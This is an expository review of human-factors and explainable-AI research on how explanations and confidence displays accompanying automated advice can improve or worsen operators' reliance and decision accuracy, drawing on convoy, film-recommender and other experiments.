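# Why Poorly Designed Explanations of Automation Can Worsen Operators' Decisions

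## What explanations are supposed to do for an operator

Automated systems advise pilots, plant crews, drivers and clinicians, who often still make the final decision. Designers frequently show a reason or a confidence figure with the advice to help these operators tell good advice from bad. Researchers in explainable AI and in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tested whether this helps. Some of these additions improve decisions, some make no difference, and some make decisions worse.

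*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports a US Army Research Laboratory experiment in which volunteers managed a convoy of three vehicles on a preplanned route through a simulated city. Whenever the convoy neared a possible hazard, a software agent named RoboLeader proposed a detour. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge the proposal. The simulation then paused until they accepted or rejected it, which took a few seconds on average. One group saw only the proposal, while another also saw a reason, such as dense fog on the road ahead. RoboLeader was right 66% of the time. When it was wrong, messages from a commander gave participants grounds to stay on the original route, but they had to notice these messages while also watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from headquarters.

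The participant in this experiment is an operator, the person who decides whether to follow, check or override an automated system. RoboLeader is a decision aid, a system that gives the operator advice but leaves the decision to the operator. An explanation is anything the interface shows with the advice to indicate why the aid gave it or how far to trust it, such as a reason, highlighted evidence or a confidence figure. The line about fog is an explanation. Human-factors researchers more often speak of automation transparency, which means making a system's goals, reasoning and limits visible to the operator. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines transparency as how well an interface lets an operator comprehend what an agent intends, how it reasons and what it will do next. A display can meet that definition without containing any sentences,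 for example by conveying information through the size of an icon on a map.

### Four outcomes of advice

Advice is right or wrong, and the operator follows it or rejects it.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Older human-factors papers call overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse". Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. Chen and colleagues add an outcome that these categories obscure, in which the operator rejects wrong advice but then makes a different mistake. This can happen when the operator has to supply a diagnosis or pick one answer from eight, but not when there are only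 two options.

An operator needs to judge an aid's advice case by case. One who accepts every proposal from a fairly good aid will follow all of its right advice without having judged any of it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, adopts a definition that requires the operator to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. The review notes that final answers alone cannot show this, because an operator who agrees with right advice may already have reached the same answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments therefore used a multi-step procedure, in most cases asking people for their own answer before showing the advice.

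Asking participants for a first answer may alter the reliance that the experimenter wants to measure. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports two studies of this kind, in which the longer participants spent making up their own minds, the less likely they were to let the AI change them. A convoy commander with 15 seconds to decide also would not normally write down a first answer.

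Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without looking for evidence against it. It is only one cause of overreliance, since an operator can search hard for contrary evidence, misjudge it and still follow wrong advice. Wright and colleagues measured complacency by counting acceptances of wrong proposals, but they also timed the decisions, reasoning that a quick acceptance suggests little deliberation while a slow one may be an honest error. Decision time is an imperfect guide too, because a good explanation could make a decision both faster and better.

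### The case for explaining

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) makes the classic argument for showing operators more about their automation. It begins with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit they could have gained from them.

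Lee and See trace such failures partly to trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust influences reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not determine it, since an operator may trust an aid and still lack the time to engage it. Safety depends on calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust and tends to produce overreliance, while trust that falls short of it is distrust and tends to produce underreliance.

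Operators need more than trust that is calibrated on average. Lee and See also ask for resolution, where trust changes substantially when capability does, and specificity, where trust attaches to particular functions and moments. An operator who knows that RoboLeader is right two times in three, and trusts it to that degree, has well-calibrated trust in the system as a whole but still can't tell which of its next six proposals to reject. Only information about the individual proposals can help with that, and an explanation is one way to provide it.

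What information would an operator need? Lee and See name three kinds:

- *performance*: what the automation does and how reliably it has done it
- *process*: how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation
- *purpose*: what its designers built it for

An operator who knows all three can learn the system's limits and foresee where it will fail, rather than finding out from an accident.

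An explanation can also expose a bad input. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an agent that displays the three constraints its plan accounts for. The operator has read intelligence reports that the agent has no access to, recognises that one constraint no longer matters, and tells the agent to ignore it. Without the explanation, the operator might never have realised that the plan could be improved. The fog message could work in the same way, because it names the hazard and the participant therefore knows which of the commander's messages to compare it with.

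Chen and colleagues turned these ideas into a design scheme, the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which much of the simulator research uses. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on, what it means and what will happen next, and the model sorts the information on a display into three corresponding levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it has considered. Level 3 covers the outcomes it projects, including the likelihood of success and any uncertainty. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator under time pressure may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome (levels 1 and 3), not the reasoning.

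They give two warnings about the model. More transparency gives the operator more to read, so it should raise workload (the demand that all current tasks together place on the operator's attention and time). They also do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because an explanation that reveals an aid to be unreliable ought to make the operator trust the aid less.

All of this assumes that the operator reads and weighs the explanation. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* often did not consider the explanations in detail, especially when the AI's suggestion matched what they already thought. This is a gap in the argument, because a second look is most needed when the operator and the aid make the same mistake.

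### Four things an explanation may improve

People who call an explanation good may mean that operators like it, that it raises their trust, that it helps them understand the system, or that they decide more accurately with it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists satisfaction, understanding, appropriate trust and reliance, and the joint performance of person and system as separate things to measure. The separation matters because the four often do not rise and fall together.

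Getting operators to like explanations is the easiest goal to meet. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) had 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers who plan shifts, judge six suggested changes to a shift plan with short explanations and six without. The staff generally welcomed the explanations, but they accepted on average 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and their confidence in their decisions hardly changed. The share of viewing time that a typical participant spent on the shift plan fell from about 71% to 64% with explanations, while the share spent on the advice and its explanations rose from about 19% to 24%. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. The same figures would also appear if the planners had checked less than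 they should, and we can't tell which happened from the number of suggestions they accepted.

Trust responds to explanation more dependably. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much its users trust it. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) holds that an explanation should raise trust only where the trust is justified, and the correlation does not show whether it was. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust questionnaires do not reveal whether people rely on a system appropriately. A person may rate a system highly merely because it tends to agree with them.

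Understanding is hard to measure because people misjudge their own. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) describes work by Chromik and colleagues in which users rated their understanding lower after being tested on it. Even real understanding may not lead to better decisions. The paper also cites Buçinca and colleagues, who argue that neither users' opinions nor their scores on tests of understanding predict well how a person and an AI will perform together.

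In the nurse-scheduling study, one version of the display drew a band around each forecast, wider where the forecast was less certain, and a help text explained this. Most of the staff misread the band. Average scores for picking out the days of highest or lowest uncertainty were between 0.28 and 0.50, where 1 is perfect. The staff scored 0.94 or better, with or without the band, when asked which days called for a change to the plan, because the interface pointed to those days directly. But the band on its own lowered their confidence from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7.

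Improving decision accuracy is the most important aim of an explanation when a wrong decision does harm. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, defines the measure of success as whether the system, including its human user, works better with the explanation than without it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy and confidence of 27 people solving visual puzzles in three stages: alone, then with an AI's answer, then with an explanation of that answer as well. With the answer, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, while confidence slipped from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale. With the explanation added, confidence rose to 3.81, but accuracy did not improve further, ending at 48.8%.

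This pattern does not always hold. In a separate experiment on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, Cohen and colleagues found that participants who saw explanations written by a language model answered 72.5% correctly, against 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. Participants also rated these explanations highest for clarity. Liking and accuracy went together here, but no one could have known that from the ratings. A change in how much people rely on the AI does not show that their accuracy has changed either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations led people to follow the AI more often, including when it was wrong, and their average accuracy did not improve.

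### Worse than what?

Readers often confuse two comparisons that recur in this research. In the first, some operators see advice with an explanation and others see the same advice without one (the advice-only condition). In the second, every operator sees an explanation, but some see more of it than others.

The first comparison should be with people who have seen the AI's answer but no explanation. If Cohen and colleagues had compared their final stage with people working alone, the explanation would have seemed to add almost 12 percentage points, but the AI's answer had produced that gain before any explanation appeared.

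*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes a study by Stowers and colleagues in which operators chose between plans for unmanned vehicles. Operators performed best, but took longer to respond, with the fullest display, which gave the agent's reasoning, projected outcomes and uncertainty. Because even the least detailed display included the agent's reasoning, the result supports giving more explanation rather than less but doesn't show whether any explanation is better than advice alone.

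The RoboLeader experiment made both comparisons at once because it had a third group, whose members saw the proposal, the reason for it and the age of the report behind it (for example, one hour). Each group had 20 members, and each member faced six wrong proposals over three missions.

| What the operator saw | Wrong proposals accepted, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Proposal only | 3.25 |
| Proposal and reason | 1.14 |
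| Proposal, reason and age of report | 2.65 |

Giving a reason cut the average number of errors by almost two thirds. Adding the age of the report then more than doubled that average. Wright and colleagues suspect that participants found the age ambiguous, because an hour-old report of fog may or may not still hold. The last two rows show that explaining more did harm. But the group with the most information still accepted fewer wrong proposals on average than the group with no explanation, so the results don't support the stronger claim that a bad explanation is worse than none.

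## The film-recommender study behind the claim

The source that writers usually cite for that stronger claim is a study of film recommendations. In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000), Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl tested explanations on users of MovieLens, a website that suggests films its users may enjoy. MovieLens relied on collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's taste from other people's ratings. It works in three steps:

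1. The user rates films they have already seen.
2. The system looks for the user's "neighbours", other people whose ratings resemble this user's.
3. It combines the neighbours' ratings of films the user has not seen into predictions, and recommends the films with the highest ones.

Recommender systems often measure resemblance in the second step with the correlation coefficient. It is 1 when two people's ratings rise and fall exactly together, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one person tends to like what the other dislikes. This procedure doesn't require information about a film's cast or subject. A faithful explanation, one that correctly describes what produced the advice, therefore has to refer to strangers' ratings, an unusual reason to give someone choosing a film.

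### Twenty-one explanations of one recommendation

In the first experiment, 78 MovieLens users saw the same recommendation with 21 different explanations. For each explanation, they used a seven-point scale to rate how likely they would be to see the film. Two of the 21 gave no supporting information, so they serve as the advice-only condition.

Those two scored 4.53 and 4.51. The highest-scoring explanation, at 5.25, was a histogram that grouped the neighbours' ratings into broad classes, so users could quickly see how many of them had liked the film. The explanations ranked 18th to 21st scored between 4.21 and 3.94, significantly below the advice-only condition. Adding this information to the recommendation made people less willing to follow it, but the drop was modest. Even the lowest score was almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale, so the worst explanation left the average participant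 undecided about the film.

A correlation of 0.4 between the user's ratings and the neighbours' was one of the numbers that put people off. That is a strong correlation for film ratings, partly because people rate inconsistently. *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues, 2004) cites work by Hill and colleagues in which people gave the same film different ratings at different times. If people's ratings don't match their own earlier ones, even two people with identical tastes will not reach a correlation of 1. A specialist who knows this reads 0.4 as good evidence. Most MovieLens users didn't have that background, so 0.4 looked like a poor mark on a scale from 0 to 1.

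The number was accurate, and an honest designer could easily have chosen to show it. The researchers attribute its low score to people not knowing what correlations between film-goers usually look like, which they needed to know to interpret the number. Ratings of willingness don't show how anyone read the number, but the explanation is plausible, and the same mistake could happen with any technical score that an interface shows to people who don't know its normal range.

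The second experiment came closer to measuring decisions. Researchers collected 743 short surveys from 210 users and found no significant difference in how accurately the different groups had chosen films. With about three and a half surveys per user, they could have missed a modest effect in either direction, so the result does not show that explanations make no difference to choices. But it also means that the only measure of choice quality did not support the first experiment. Even so, 86% of the 97 people who answered an exit survey wanted MovieLens to keep the explanations.

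### From less willing to worse decisions

The 2004 article, a survey of ways to evaluate recommender systems, describes the 2000 study in much stronger terms. In a passage on how sure a system is of its recommendations, Herlocker and colleagues describe the study as a comparison of confidence displays. They write that, compared with showing no confidence at all, the best displays were much better and the worst "worsened decision-making".

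A few pages later, the same article describes the study again, this time as a test of explanations, and reports that the explanations users preferred "led users to increase their estimate of the probability" that they would see the film. The second description is the accurate one, because participants stated how willing they were to follow a recommendation, and nobody scored their decisions as right or wrong. The first description is also imprecise about what participants saw, because some of the 21 explanations, such as the presence of a favourite actor, did not indicate the system's confidence.

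The two descriptions can be reconciled if the recommendation was sound, as Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl judged it to be. A user put off by an explanation was then making a mistake, and lower willingness meant a worse decision. In the terms used for operators and decision aids, the low-scoring explanations would have caused underreliance. But the 78 people presumably had different tastes in films, so the same recommendation can hardly have been right for all of them.

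A more serious problem is that the experiment had no trials with wrong advice. An explanation that made people eager to see every film MovieLens proposed, including the ones they would hate, would have ranked first. The histogram may have scored 5.25 because it helped people recognise good recommendations or because it made them more willing to accept any recommendation, and the experiment's design gives no way to tell which.

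The study does support the narrower claim that adding an explanation can make people less inclined to follow advice than the advice alone would, and that even a correct figure can do this if people misread it. That is reason enough to test a display before releasing it. The study does not establish whether a bad explanation makes an operator's decisions worse. Operators often have other tasks competing for their attention, and their mistakes may do far more harm than choosing a bad film. Answering that question requires experiments that score each decision, as Wright and colleagues did with RoboLeader's proposals. The 2004 article similarly suggests that the best way to judge a confidence display may be to measure how good people's decisions are with and without it.

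### Can users predict what they will think later?

In *Explaining Recommendations* (2005), Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney argued that an explanation should help people make an informed judgement about an item instead of selling it to them. In their test, participants rated a recommended book based only on the explanation, read online reviews of it, and then rated it again. They read reviews because reading a whole book would take too long for an experiment. If the explanation had helped people make an informed judgement, the two ratings would match.

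Bilgic and Mooney also looked at the correlation between people's first and second ratings, because the average difference between the two can hide errors. Someone who overrates one book by two points and underrates the next by two has an average error of zero, even though the explanations didn't help them judge either book. The correlation is high only if people can tell the books they will like from the ones they won't.

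On this test, bar charts of the kind that had persuaded MovieLens users did badly. Charts that leaned towards positive ratings led people to overestimate the books. This is unsurprising, because collaborative filtering recommends an item when the neighbours rated it highly. A chart of the neighbours' ratings will therefore look favourable for nearly every recommended item, including the mistaken ones. It encourages people to accept recommendations but gives them little help in deciding which to reject.

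Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, name these two properties persuasiveness and effectiveness. A persuasive explanation convinces people to try or buy something, and an effective one helps them make good decisions. They list five further aims, including transparency and satisfaction, and point out that improving an explanation on one aim can make it worse on another. They used Bilgic and Mooney's two ratings in four experiments. The clearest results came from the third, in which 47 people judged digital cameras on seven-point scales before and after reading customer reviews.

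| Explanation shown | Average size of the gap between ratings | Satisfaction with the explanation | First ratings that people declined to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart of customer ratings | 1.77 | 2.83 | 23.9% |
| Type, brand and price | 1.14 | 2.38 | 16.7% |
| The three features this person cared about most | 1.88 | 3.27 | 1.6% |

People were significantly more satisfied with the personalised explanation than with the one that listed the same three features for everybody, but they were also significantly worse at predicting their own later opinion with it. Almost everyone who saw it felt able to give a rating. Hearing about the features they cared about seems to have made people more willing to judge a camera without making their judgement more accurate. The accuracy result calls for some caution because the gap was calculated without participants who declined to rate a camera, and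 far more people declined in the other two groups.

The bar chart did not cause the overrating that Tintarev and Masthoff had predicted from Bilgic and Mooney's result. On average, people's ratings rose by 0.77 after they read the reviews, which means they had underrated the cameras. Some participants distrusted the charts because they showed only a handful of reviewers or because every rating was good, and one wrote that "there has to be some opposers". However, the reviews leaned positive, which probably raised the second ratings in all three groups. Whether a favourable chart misleads people may therefore depend on how suspicious it makes them.

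In the fourth experiment, 48 people rated short films and then watched them. The smallest gap, 1.09 points, came from an explanation that said only whether the film was in a list of the top 50 short films. The two explanations that described the film had gaps of 1.78 and 1.69. But people given the bare explanation declined to make 28.9% of the first ratings, against 7.0% and 11.4% in the other groups, and many of the ratings they did make were near the middle of the scale. The measure can therefore make an uninformative explanation look accurate when it only leads people to avoid high or low ratings, since someone who always answers 4 out of 7 can never be wrong by more than three points.

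### Choosing the wrong film

Persuasive explanations can do damage by pushing people towards items that don't suit them. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) cites evidence that such explanations change choices most when the item already fits the person's preferences, but they can also work when the match is poor. Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, asked 129 people which films in a pool of 400 they had seen and liked. Three recommendation algorithms predicted how each person would rank the films they had not seen. In each of 12 tasks, participants chose between a film from the top third of their predicted ranking, one from the middle and one from the bottom.

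In two tasks, participants saw only each film's title, poster and synopsis. In the others, they also saw four short remarks taken from reviews, such as "action-packed" or "predictable". A balanced explanation had two favourable remarks and two unfavourable ones. In some tasks, the researchers changed the split for one film to three to one or four to none.

| Explanations shown | Chose the best match | Chose the middle match | Chose the worst match |
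|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Balanced for all three films | 40% | 28% | 32% |
| Favourable for the worst match, balanced for the others | 36% | 27% | 38% |
| Unfavourable for the worst match, balanced for the others | 50% | 29% | 21% |

When the worst match came with a favourable explanation, people chose it slightly more often than the best match. This is closer to the claim about bad explanations than anything in the 2000 study, because it compares people's choices with those made without an explanation and scores them against a standard. The margins of error are 6 to 9 percentage points either way, so the individual differences are uncertain, and the small shift between the first two rows could be noise. The standard is also only a prediction of what each person would enjoy, since nobody watched the films. Slant was not always harmful. Unfavourable remarks about the worst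 match moved people towards the best one, so the effect depended on whether the slant was true to the film.

People do not seem to object to a favourable slant. In *Tell Me the Good Stuff* (2025), another 129 participants gave purely positive explanations of popular films higher ratings for trust, transparency and satisfaction than explanations that mentioned drawbacks. They also rated the positive explanations higher for effectiveness, which a one-sided explanation ought to lack. The placement of the negative remarks and people's familiarity with the films may have contributed to these results. Still, a designer who relied on such ratings would choose the kind of explanation that drew people to films that suited them less in the experiment by Balog and colleagues.

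Users' ratings are also a poor way to detect untrue explanations. In *From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025), 326 people rated explanations that a language model had written for film recommendations. Some explanations drew on the recommender's actual calculations. Others linked the film to ones the user had liked before, which is easy to follow but is not how this recommender reached its result. Participants rated all the types favorably, with only moderate differences between them. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from 216 people with those from 14 language models. Neither the people nor the models reliably detected false statements in the explanations.

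### Do users understand a confidence display?

An obvious remedy for the misread correlation is to show confidence in a form that people understand. In *Investigating Confidence Displays for Top-N Recommendations*, Shani, Rokach and colleagues tested understanding directly by showing 32 engineering students song recommendations with 11 kinds of confidence display and asking how confident the system was. The researchers had set the confidence level, so they knew the right answer each time.

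The students did best with a simple up or down arrow and with a dial that looked like a car's fuel gauge. They did worst with a row of five stars on which a coloured band marked the range where the predicted rating might lie. Shani and colleagues suspect that the students mistook it for an ordinary star rating. If so, the error resembles the one with the correlation of 0.4, in which people also read an unfamiliar quantity as if it were a familiar one. A short explanation of the displays significantly improved scores for both the star band and the fuel gauge, so even the familiar-looking gauge was not entirely clear without one.

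In a second study, 160 people, mostly students, judged whether suggested tags fitted a photograph and whether suggested films were related to a given film. Some suggestions came with the fuel gauge, the star band, or a bar chart like the signal indicator on a mobile phone, and others with no display. None of the displays significantly improved accuracy, and they slowed people down. People took more than 30 seconds to correctly recognise good photo tags with any of the displays, and less than 25 without one. Afterwards, 22% of participants said the displays had helped them and another 36% said they had helped somewhat.

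Shani and colleagues point out that people could often judge these suggestions for themselves, especially the photo tags, and that a confidence display might be more useful when they can't, as when choosing a hotel they have never visited. A wrong display could also do the most harm in those cases. In one query out of ten, the researchers attached high confidence to a weak suggestion, and people then called it relevant significantly more often. "Don't know" answers fell by almost the same amount, which suggests that the display mainly swayed people who were unsure. The effect was stronger among participants who had seen confidence displays from the start than among those who had judged suggestions without them for the first half of the session.

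## How an added explanation can lower decision accuracy

An explanation can change how often operators follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. The effect on overall accuracy depends on the size of both changes and on how often the aid is right. In a task with two possible answers, such as accepting or rejecting a detour, a short calculation shows when the explanation lowers accuracy.

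### Weighing the two changes

Suppose an aid gives right advice with probability *a*. The operator follows its advice with probability *p* when it is right and probability *q* when it is wrong. The operator decides correctly by following right advice, which happens in a share *a* × *p* of all cases, or by rejecting wrong advice, which happens in a share (1 − *a*) × (1 − *q*). So:

accuracy = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *q*)

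If an explanation raises both *p* and *q*, accuracy gains *a* times the rise in *p* and loses (1 − *a*) times the rise in *q*. When an aid is right 80% of the time, right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so the explanation lowers accuracy only if *q* rises more than four times as much as *p*.

If an explanation for this aid's advice raises *p* from 0.90 to 0.93 and *q* from 0.40 to 0.60, the operator's decisions over 1,000 cases change as follows.

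| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, out of 800 | 720 | 744 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 840 | 824 |

The operator gets 24 more cases right and 40 more wrong, and accuracy falls from 84.0% to 82.4%.

A loss like this is more likely when *p* is already high. If an operator follows 90% of right advice, *p* can rise by at most 10 percentage points, while *q* can still rise by 60. If the explanation persuaded this operator to accept everything, accuracy would drop to 80%, the aid's own rate. Accepting everything would instead raise accuracy to 80% for an operator who scored 70% with the advice alone. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use this difference to explain why experiments on explanations have produced conflicting results. They argue that explanations tend to make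 people trust an aid whether or not it is right, so accuracy often rises where the aid outperforms the person and can fall where the person does better.

With the advice alone, the operator in the table is more accurate than the aid because they reject 120 pieces of wrong advice and only 80 pieces of right advice. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives general conditions under which a person and an aid are more accurate together than either is alone. These depend on whether one can catch the other's mistakes. The paper's analysis of seven clinical case studies describes a "dominance trap", in which an aid's large advantage in accuracy gradually weakens people's habit of correcting it. A persuasive explanation could have the same effect.

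### More willing or more discerning?

An operator can also become more accurate without getting better at judging advice. A more sceptical operator using the same aid might follow 70% of its right advice and 20% of its wrong advice, and so decide correctly 72% of the time. An explanation that raises both rates by 10 percentage points would bring accuracy to 78%, because the operator follows more advice and most of it is right.

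Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two kinds of change. *Sensitivity* here is how well an operator tells right advice from wrong, and *bias* is how readily the operator follows advice. A common measure of sensitivity is *d′* = z(*p*) − z(*q*), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For the sceptical operator, *d′* is 1.37 with or without the explanation, so only the bias has changed. For the operator in the table, *d′* falls from 1.53 to 1.22, so the explanation made that operator worse at telling right advice from wrong.

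A change in bias can do harm even when it improves accuracy, because the two kinds of error seldom cost the same. Suppose rejecting right advice leads to an unnecessary inspection, which costs 1 unit, and following wrong advice leads to an accident, which costs 10. Over 1,000 cases, the explanation reduces the sceptical operator's unnecessary inspections from 240 to 160, which saves 80 units, but increases accidents from 40 to 60, which adds 200. Accuracy improves by 6 points, yet the total cost rises from 640 to 760 units. For this aid, equal rises in *p* and *q* increase the total cost whenever following wrong advice costs more than four times as much as rejecting right advice.

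Real results can be hard to classify. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an aid that used several kinds of data. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the aid gave a single combined verdict, and by 3.8 points when it gave a separate verdict for each kind of data. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers do not treat the gain in appropriate reliance as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

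A person who agrees with advice, whether right or wrong, has not necessarily relied on it. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) therefore count only the cases where a person's first answer differs from the advice. They measure how often people switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong. Accuracy can be calculated without separating reliance from agreement, but a designer needs to separate them to understand why accuracy changed.

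Fok and Weld raise a different objection, that *p* and *q* depend on how each decision turned out. They imagine two identical loan applications that receive the same advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. An operator had no way of knowing which piece of advice to reject. They would rather ask whether operators follow the aid when the aid is more likely to be right than the operators are. Their objection doesn't change the arithmetic, but it implies that where chance partly decides the outcome, no explanation can reduce *q* to zero without also lowering *p*.

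### Reading takes attention

An operator has to read an explanation to benefit from it, which leaves less time for other work. In the RoboLeader experiment, a participant who spent a few seconds reading the reason for a detour might miss the message that contradicted it. Operators spend this time on every recommendation, including the large majority that are correct. Reading explanations may also harm performance on other tasks, such as watching for threats, which a score for following advice doesn't measure.

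People may respond to the extra demand of an explanation by checking less. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on the limits of human time and mental capacity, and concludes that people may accept a model's output without proper verification when a task demands more than they can process. Others may skip the explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinicians who had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. An explanation that operators skip does little harm in itself, but a designer who assumes they read it may leave out other safeguards.

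### Reasons as a sign of competence

People may also trust an aid more because it gives reasons, whatever those reasons are. The usual evidence for this is an experiment that did not involve advice from machines. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had an experimenter approach 120 people at a university copying machine and ask to use it first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", or a real one, that the experimenter was in a rush. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

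| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, points out that this result is weak evidence for the claim it is often cited to prove, that any reason will do. The groups behind the 60% and the 93% had 15 people each, so the difference between them is five people. The empty reason also made no difference when the favour was big. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran further experiments at copying machines and did not reproduce the result, although Gelman notes that these used partly different requests. Langer and her co-authors replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which is a much weaker claim than the popular one.

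If the original pattern is real, it is only partly reassuring. Operators might scrutinise the reasons for a momentous decision, but much of their work consists of routine acceptances. Each of these may feel more like a small request, such as letting someone copy five pages, and operators may accept it without scrutinising the reasons.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested empty explanations in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw empty ones, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". People who saw empty explanations generally rated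 their trust in the app about as high as people who saw real ones, and higher than people who saw none. Four out of ten people in each group with explanations chose the salad, while nobody in the group without them did.

These figures are only suggestive because each group had only ten people. One of the empty explanations also had some content, since it promised that the user would "reach the best result with the recommendation". The four people who chose the salad after seeing the empty explanations said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise. The salad was also not clearly wrong, because the mother was willing to eat it if avoiding it would mean losing too much progress. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that empty explanations make people more willing to follow advice, but it did not test whether their decisions got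 worse.

Other experiments found that poor explanations made people trust the AI less. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people an image classifier with explanations that either made sense to humans or didn't. People who saw explanations that made little sense significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. A weak explanation can thus lower *p* as well as raise *q*. A misread number, like the correlation of 0.4 on MovieLens, can also lower *p*.

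Shymanski et al. had 189 people practise choosing the best age to start claiming US Social Security payments, then tested them without help. During practice, one group received useful explanations, which reflected how the correct answer came about, one received empty explanations, which added no new information, and one received none. People found the useful and empty explanations equally satisfying, but those given useful ones made significantly smaller errors in the test than those given empty ones. People given empty explanations did not do significantly worse than those given none. However, the explanations in this experiment came with correct answers after each practice case, so they could not have led anyone to accept a wrong answer.

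### Overrating one's own understanding

An explanation may make operators feel they understand the aid well enough to know when to check it, even if they do not. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated a related effect, the illusion of explanatory depth, in 2002. Participants rated how well they understood 48 everyday things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step account of how four of these worked, answered a question that required real understanding, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the mechanisms. They overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

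One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not how short-range radio carries the sound. Similarly, an operator who has used an aid for months knows which button accepts a proposal and roughly what the displayed reasons look like, and may mistake this familiarity for knowledge of when the aid fails.

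Rozenblit and Keil asked people to produce explanations, whereas operators receive them. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* holds that people who watch an explanation are also particularly prone to overestimate how much they have understood. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that this illusion may grow when a source seems authoritative or when people mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. Fluent writing may add to it. Koch (2026) argues in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that readers find it hard to tell whether they have understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one.

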